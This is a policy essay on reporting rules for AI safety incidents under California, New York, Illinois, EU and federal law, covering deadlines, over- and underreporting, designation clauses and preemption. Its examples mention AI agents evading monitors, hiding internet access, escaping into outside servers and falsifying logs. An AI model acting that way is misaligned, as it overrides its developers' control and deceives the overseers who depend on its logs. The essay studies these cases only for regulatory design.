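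For now, underreporting looks like the greater danger. Euractiv found no formal report from OpenAI on RubyGems or DseWiki, and there is no public sign that any authority has received too many reports. But much of the underreporting may be lawful, as with the losses of control that California's attorney general alleges at OpenAI, and better compliance would not fix that part.

This could change quickly after the first large penalty. Companies would conclude that the authorities do detect and penalize failures to report, and would raise their estimates of both p and F. New York's higher maximum of $3 million for later violations would have a similar effect, since it lowers the threshold in the first example from 10% to about 3%.

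### Who will read the reports

If an official needs two hours to read a report and compare it with earlier ones, 20 reports would take one official a week, while 20,000 would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 people working full-time for a year. New York's DFS office, which recently hired its first full-time employee, could not handle 20,000 reports.

If there are only a few reports, the expertise of the officials who read them will matter more than the number of officials. To judge whether a model's deception increased the risk of a catastrophe, an official has to understand what the monitor was for, how the model evaded it and which other safeguards remained. Cal OES is an emergency management agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It knows how to coordinate a response once people are in danger, but interpreting an AI agent's logs takes different skills. The DFS office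 can draw on colleagues who supervise banks' cybersecurity, whose expertise is more relevant but still not the same. The AI Office supervises the models themselves and should be better placed to ask technical questions.

The state agencies could ask the federal government for help, but it has lost some of its capacity. Mother Jones reports that in January 2025 the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats. The administration also eliminated a third of the workforce of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

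A short deadline is little use if nobody reads the report when it arrives. California and New York both require their agencies to review developers' reports, but neither law sets a time limit for the review. A developer could work all weekend to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and then wait weeks for a response. Each agency should at least have somebody check new reports every day, including weekends, and pass urgent ones to a specialist.

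### Cheaper reports and better ones

In the EU, California and New York, developers can already file a short first report and amend it later. This makes filing easier, which helps against underreporting but makes overreporting worse. In Takáts's model, if filing costs a bank very little compared with monitoring, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. He therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report. Such a fee would be a mistake for AI at present, because it would give companies another reason not to report.

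A better approach is to make the later reports more useful. Dipple-Johnstone described callers who told the ICO that a breach affected many customers but had no permission from their general counsel to say more. He asked organisations to send someone with enough authority and to say when the remaining information would arrive. An AI developer could put that date in its first report. If it later finds that the event wasn't reportable, it should say so in an amendment, and the agency should leave the event out of its annual totals.

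Letting companies report similar events together would reduce the number of reports. The Code already allows this to some extent, and the DFS office could probably permit it by regulation. If a faulty filter let an agent hide its internet access 400 times, one report could give the cause, the dates, the number of events and a full description of the worst one. The deadline should run from the first event the company discovers, so that the company can't delay the report by waiting for more events.

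Events reported in one batch need a common cause. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied the reports banks file on large cash transactions. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that big reports combining unrelated people's transactions were not useful. A monthly list of everything strange a company's models did would have the same defect. It could also hide a serious event, so any event that harms somebody or reaches an outsider's computer should have its own report.

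Near misses should be reported through a separate channel, so that an official can tell an escape that failed from one that killed people without reading the whole report. The aviation system suggests that the body receiving near-miss reports should not also impose penalties. An independent research institute could collect the reports, look for common faults and warn every developer without naming the source. It would need a legal guarantee that prosecutors and claimants could not obtain its files, since otherwise a careful general counsel would advise against reporting to it. Even then, developers might report only the near misses that make their safeguards look good.

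Feedback from regulators is probably the easiest remedy. The ICO's officers prevented many unnecessary reports by talking to the people who called. There are so few frontier developers that the DFS office could speak to each of them several times a year. It could also publish hypothetical examples of deception that it does and doesn't want reported, which would clarify the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" more than further memoranda from law firms would.

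A regulator that wants fewer reports should say so early. FinCEN publicly raised concerns about defensive filing in 2005, yet banks were still filing 4.7 million suspicious activity reports a year when it told them to file fewer, according to Rubenfeld (2025), in *FinCEN continues US deregulatory push, telling banks to file fewer reports*. By then, banks had spent two decades building systems to produce these reports. Advice to report less also has risks, especially from a government that wants less regulation in general, so a regulator should specify which reports it doesn't need.

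A law could protect companies that act in good faith in two ways. It could limit how claimants and prosecutors use a report against the company that filed it, which would make filing less risky and encourage reports. Or it could reduce the penalty for a company that investigated an event and reasonably decided not to report it, which would discourage defensive filing. Takáts proposes something like the second approach for banks, with a period without fines for those that have reported well.

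American regulators are moving cautiously in that direction for banks. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed rules that would focus more on whether a bank gives law enforcement useful information and less on technical compliance. Jones Day (2026) explains that providing highly useful information would count in a bank's favour when regulators consider enforcement, but would not guarantee immunity.

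AI developers need the first protection more, because most of the harm they risk by filing comes from what others may do with the report. This protection should cover the report but not the facts in it. If a model causes a patient's death, the family should still be able to obtain the logs, question the engineers and prove negligence, even if they can't show the jury the account the company sent to Cal OES. Without that limit, a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by putting all the damaging evidence in its report.

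## Ways to align the laws themselves

To avoid duplicate reports, California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of compliance with their own. No suitable federal rule exists yet. California is considering changes that would bring its reporting deadline closer to New York's but could make the two states' definitions, which now match, differ.

### When a federal rule can replace a state one

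SB 53's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It doesn't have to require any report to California. The New York State Senate's text gives the DFS office the same power on almost the same terms.

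The condition about purpose excludes federal rules that cover some of the same events for a different purpose. For example, a listed company may have to tell its investors if its model attacks another business, but neither state could designate that disclosure rule because it exists to inform shareholders.

Each state compares a federal rule with its own requirements, so it could qualify in one state but not the other. If Congress required reports within ten days, Cal OES could accept that as stricter than 15 days, but the DFS office could hardly treat ten days as equivalent to 72 hours. A developer could then use its federal report in California but would still have to file separately in New York.

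Designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to each state's office that it intends to comply through the federal rule. The developer then satisfies the state duty to the extent that it follows the federal rule, until it withdraws the declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, for example because Congress has weakened it.

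A developer that makes the declaration takes a risk, because breaking the federal rule then also violates state law. For example, if the federal deadline is 48 hours and a developer that has made both declarations reports after 60, it breaks the federal rule and two state laws. Without the declarations, it would have met both states' deadlines. Even voluntary guidance would become binding on a developer that had declared it would comply.

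New York requires a developer that reports an incident to the federal authorities to send the DFS office a copy at the same time. This keeps the state informed without making the developer write a second report. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES might receive nothing. Its annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so if every large developer switched to a federal rule, the summary could be empty. California should copy New York's requirement, which would place almost no extra burden on developers.

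The federal route covers only incident reports. Large developers would still owe both states their regular summaries of the risk from internal use.

Neither state appears to have designated anything, and they would have little to choose from. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CSIS describes a voluntary framework, set up by the federal government in June 2026, under which companies give the government access to models before release, but this does not replace reporting after an accident.

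The word "federal" also excludes the EU and other states. Cal OES can't designate the Code of Practice, although some of the Code's deadlines are much shorter than California's. It also can't accept a report made to New York, although the two states define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York's clause has the same limits. A European standard could qualify only indirectly, if a federal agency adopted it in its own guidance.

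### California reconsiders SB 53

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack well and doesn't depend on anyone being injured. OpenAI did not expressly ask for a duty to report such conduct, but monitoring would help companies notice incidents, which matters because no reporting deadline runs until they do.

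Governor Gavin Newsom of California went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill containing some of the order's other ideas.

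Anthropic and OpenAI sent the governor their proposals in October. Both supported wider incident reporting, including cases in which a model bypasses its safeguards or exceeds the authority it was given, according to iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. They disagreed mainly about how to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted to let the attorney general ask a court to suspend it, while OpenAI wanted to require developers to build and use their own emergency shutdown mechanisms.

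The companies' support makes a wider definition politically easier, but it will be hard to word. Models exceed their authority all the time in small ways, such as installing a software package without permission. If companies had to report every such act, Cal OES could receive reports of all the tens of thousands of events that OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating. A narrower test could cover cases where a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission or disables a safeguard during ordinary work.

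The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts. It recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also proposes letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a model that threatens a catastrophe. The best argument for a short deadline is that the state could hardly use that power well if it heard about the danger two weeks late.

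None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" after he takes office in January.

### What 48 hours would do to the order of filings

California's report is now usually the last one due. With a 48-hour deadline, it would often be the first, apart from any emergency notice. It would be due a day before New York's if both periods started together, and at the same time as the Code's two-day report on infrastructure.

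But the periods might not start together, because a developer could argue that California's starts only when it confirms the incident, while New York's can start when it reasonably believes one has occurred. If California shortened its deadline without changing the trigger, which report was due first would depend on how long confirmation took. In this example, a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief at 09:00 on Monday.

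| Developer confirms the incident | California's report due, if confirmation starts the period | New York's report due | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Wednesday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00 | California |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00 | Both together |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | Friday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00 | New York |

California's report is therefore due first only if the developer confirms the incident within 24 hours of forming a reasonable belief. A developer that took a week to confirm it would have nine days from forming that belief to report, so a legislature that wanted faster reports would need to change what triggers the deadline as well as its length.

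The invented company whose agent falsified its logs would also have missed a 48-hour deadline. It decided to report to New York exactly 48 hours after the first warning and filed six hours later. Counting cautiously, from the first warning, it would have been six hours late in California even if it had sent the same report to both states. A company with a 48-hour deadline would have to draft its report on the first day and decide on the second day whether to file it.

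The shorter deadline could also make California's designation clause harder to use. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline would easily qualify today, but Cal OES would then have to decide whether 72 hours was "substantially equivalent" to 48. It could reasonably decide that it wasn't, and the developer would again have to file separate reports.

The wider definition would have a larger effect, moving California closer to the EU but further from New York. Suppose an agent escapes, breaks into a company's server and copies its code, but nobody is hurt. Under a revised SB 53, its developer might have to report this to Cal OES within 48 hours. A signatory of the Code might have to report the same event to the AI Office within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach. New York law would probably still not require a report.

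New York could follow California without a new act if the DFS office used its rulemaking power. A developer might object that a regulation can't widen a definition that the legislature wrote. The office could answer that it was leaving the definition unchanged and asking for a separate report on escapes. The legislature could settle the matter by copying California's new definition, as it copied the old one.

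### Illinois adds a fourth set of reports

Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and its attorney general. Illinois also requires the same 24-hour emergency notice as California and New York.

KPMG's comparison gives the reporting period as 72 hours but doesn't specify what starts it, so developers should check the statute before assuming that it starts as New York's does. A clearer difference from New York is that the attorney general, who can sue developers, receives every report directly, including the first, which a developer writes when it knows least about the incident.

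The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who compares a company's incident log with its safety framework may notice a failure that the company should have reported. According to KPMG, Illinois is the only one of the three states to require these audits, which shows that states can copy a common text and still add to it.

Like the other two laws, Illinois's law lets developers meet its reporting duty by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal rule. But for now, a developer that files in all three states must send the same short description of the incident to four state bodies. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. Even if new laws borrow California's definitions, each might add its own portal, login and contact person.

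### Preemption and the federal bills

The federal government has tried harder to stop state AI laws than to replace them. In 2025 Congress debated and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would preempt (override) existing and future state laws, according to CSIS.

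An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers must keep reporting unless Congress overrides the duty or a court blocks it. In August, KPMG thought it unclear whether the federal government would challenge the three states' laws, and whether the states' willingness to accept federal reporting rules would reduce that risk. That willingness may help the states argue that they aren't burdening companies needlessly, but it wouldn't protect their reporting duties from a federal statute that expressly overrode them.

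Two bills in Congress from September 2025 take different approaches. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would temporarily stop states from enforcing much of their AI regulation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, but would not replace the states' incident reports. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress doesn't pass them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the next Congress and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

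### What other reporting systems managed to standardise

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* in February 2025. It lists 29 items for describing an incident, such as the kind of harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system involved. If two countries use the same items, researchers can compare their incidents. But countries still decide for themselves which events companies must report, to whom and by when. A common form like this would help the DFS office and the AI Office recognise the same fault in two reports, but a developer with four deadlines would still have to meet all four.

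In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements, in force or proposed, to report cyber incidents. Its report, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, recommended a model definition, a model form and a deadline of 72 hours after an organisation reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. New York's AI law uses nearly the same trigger and the same period. But the department could only recommend these models, and other agencies kept their own rules, including the one for listed companies, which still has its own trigger and deadline.

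The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial regulators, published a common format for banks' incident reports in April 2025. It covers initial, intermediate and final reports, so a bank can update one set of information as it learns more. Each regulator chooses how much of the format to adopt and keeps its own triggers and deadlines. The regulators probably agreed to the format only because none of them had to give up a rule.

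In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS2. A company would submit a report once, through a system run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass it to the right authorities. Most of the laws' definitions and deadlines would still differ. The proposal did not include serious incident reports under the AI Act, so a developer whose agent stole personal data would still have to report separately to the AI Office.

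In all these systems, forms and filing channels proved easier to share than definitions. An authority can accept another's form without changing the information it seeks, but changing its definition means giving up reports that its legislature asked for or accepting reports it has no use for.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it would save | What would remain different | What it would take |
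|---|---|---|---|
| Shared form | Rewriting the same facts for each authority | Which events to report and when | Agreement between the authorities |
| Shared deadline | Tracking several dates | Which events to report | A new law in California and changes to the EU's Code |
| Shared definitions | Separate legal decisions about each event | Deadlines and filing channels | New laws in each state and the EU |
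| Mutual recognition | Duplicate reports on events that both laws cover | Events that only one law covers | Wider designation clauses and an equivalent EU rule |
| One federal rule | Separate state reports, if it replaced them | The report to the AI Office | An act of Congress |

The four items that California and New York require are only a minimum, so as a first step the two offices could adopt one form, with optional fields for the details that the Code requires. Everything beyond the four items should stay optional, because an engineer should not have to answer 29 compulsory questions in the first 72 hours.

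New York's 72-hour limit and reasonable-belief trigger are the best candidates for a shared deadline. California would receive reports 12 days earlier if both periods started at the same time. Cutting another 24 hours would gain little in comparison, and the deadline would no longer match New York's. OpenAI took weeks to learn that its agent had opened the Medicare files, so better monitoring could save far more time than a shorter deadline. EU rules already allow a developer to file within 72 hours for everything except the Code's two-day category.

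The case for a 48-hour deadline is stronger if California gains the power to shut a model down, because a day's delay could then matter. But the 24-hour emergency notice already covers the most urgent incidents. The state could require developers to send that notice to Cal OES as well as the police, and Cal OES would then get those warnings sooner than under a 48-hour rule for all incidents.

Shared definitions would save developers the most work, but America and Europe are unlikely to agree on all of them, because the EU also wants reports of harms such as large-scale discrimination. A common core is more realistic. Every authority could require reports of stolen weights, escapes into outside systems and the defeat of important monitoring, and each could add its own categories. California's rewrite is a good chance to draft that core. SB 53 already directs the state's Department of Technology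 to recommend updates each year that take account of international standards, according to the Governor of California (2025).

Mutual recognition would need only a small change to the designation clauses. If "federal" became "federal, state or foreign", Cal OES could accept a report made under New York's law, as long as it received a copy at the same time. A comparable rule in a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents lets a company skip a report to the federal cybersecurity agency if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timeline, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. For the states, it would work better to have the developer send copies than to have agencies share reports, because Cal OES apparently can't send reports to other states.

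Recognition would work less well between California and the EU, because there may be no European report for California to recognise if a model deceives its developer but harms nobody. Legislators may also dislike tying a state duty to a text that the EU can change. The existing clauses partly address that objection by requiring the state to withdraw its approval if the other rule becomes too weak.

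### Who would gain from one federal rule

Companies have reason to prefer a single national rule because it would replace a growing number of state reports and let engineers spend the first days of an incident containing it. OpenAI's August statement suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard. Industry's strongest argument is about paperwork, since identical reports to several states add little to anyone's knowledge. Its argument about deadlines is weaker, because a company that can write a report for New York in 72 hours can send it elsewhere at the same time.

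State politicians reply that they acted while Congress did not. Newsom has said that California's policy "should be the national baseline", as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports. He has since asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or use it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a more practical reason to let the states continue, which is that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. Little of that evidence exists yet, because Cal OES hasn't published its first annual summary and New York's reporting duty hasn't started. Anyone writing a federal rule now would have to guess which definitions produce useful reports.

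Safety advocates fear that a common rule would be weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group ARI argues that California's law lacks independent verification, minimum safety standards and emergency powers. It also argues that federal law is hard to change. California can amend its definition of an incident within a year or two, but Congress could take much longer even if everyone agreed. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency update the list of reportable incidents.

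New York's experience partly supports the advocates' fear. When the state rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, it cut the maximum penalties by 90% and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. But it kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois later adopted the same deadline and added audits. A federal law that overrode state laws would prevent states from going further, as Illinois did.

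The advocates therefore object mainly to a federal ceiling. A federal floor could require a report within 72 hours, with copies to the states, and let an agency update the definition. States could designate the federal rule if it met their conditions, and most developers would then need to write only one American report. States could still require more. California, for example, could keep requiring reports on escapes that hurt nobody while Congress decided whether to require them nationwide.
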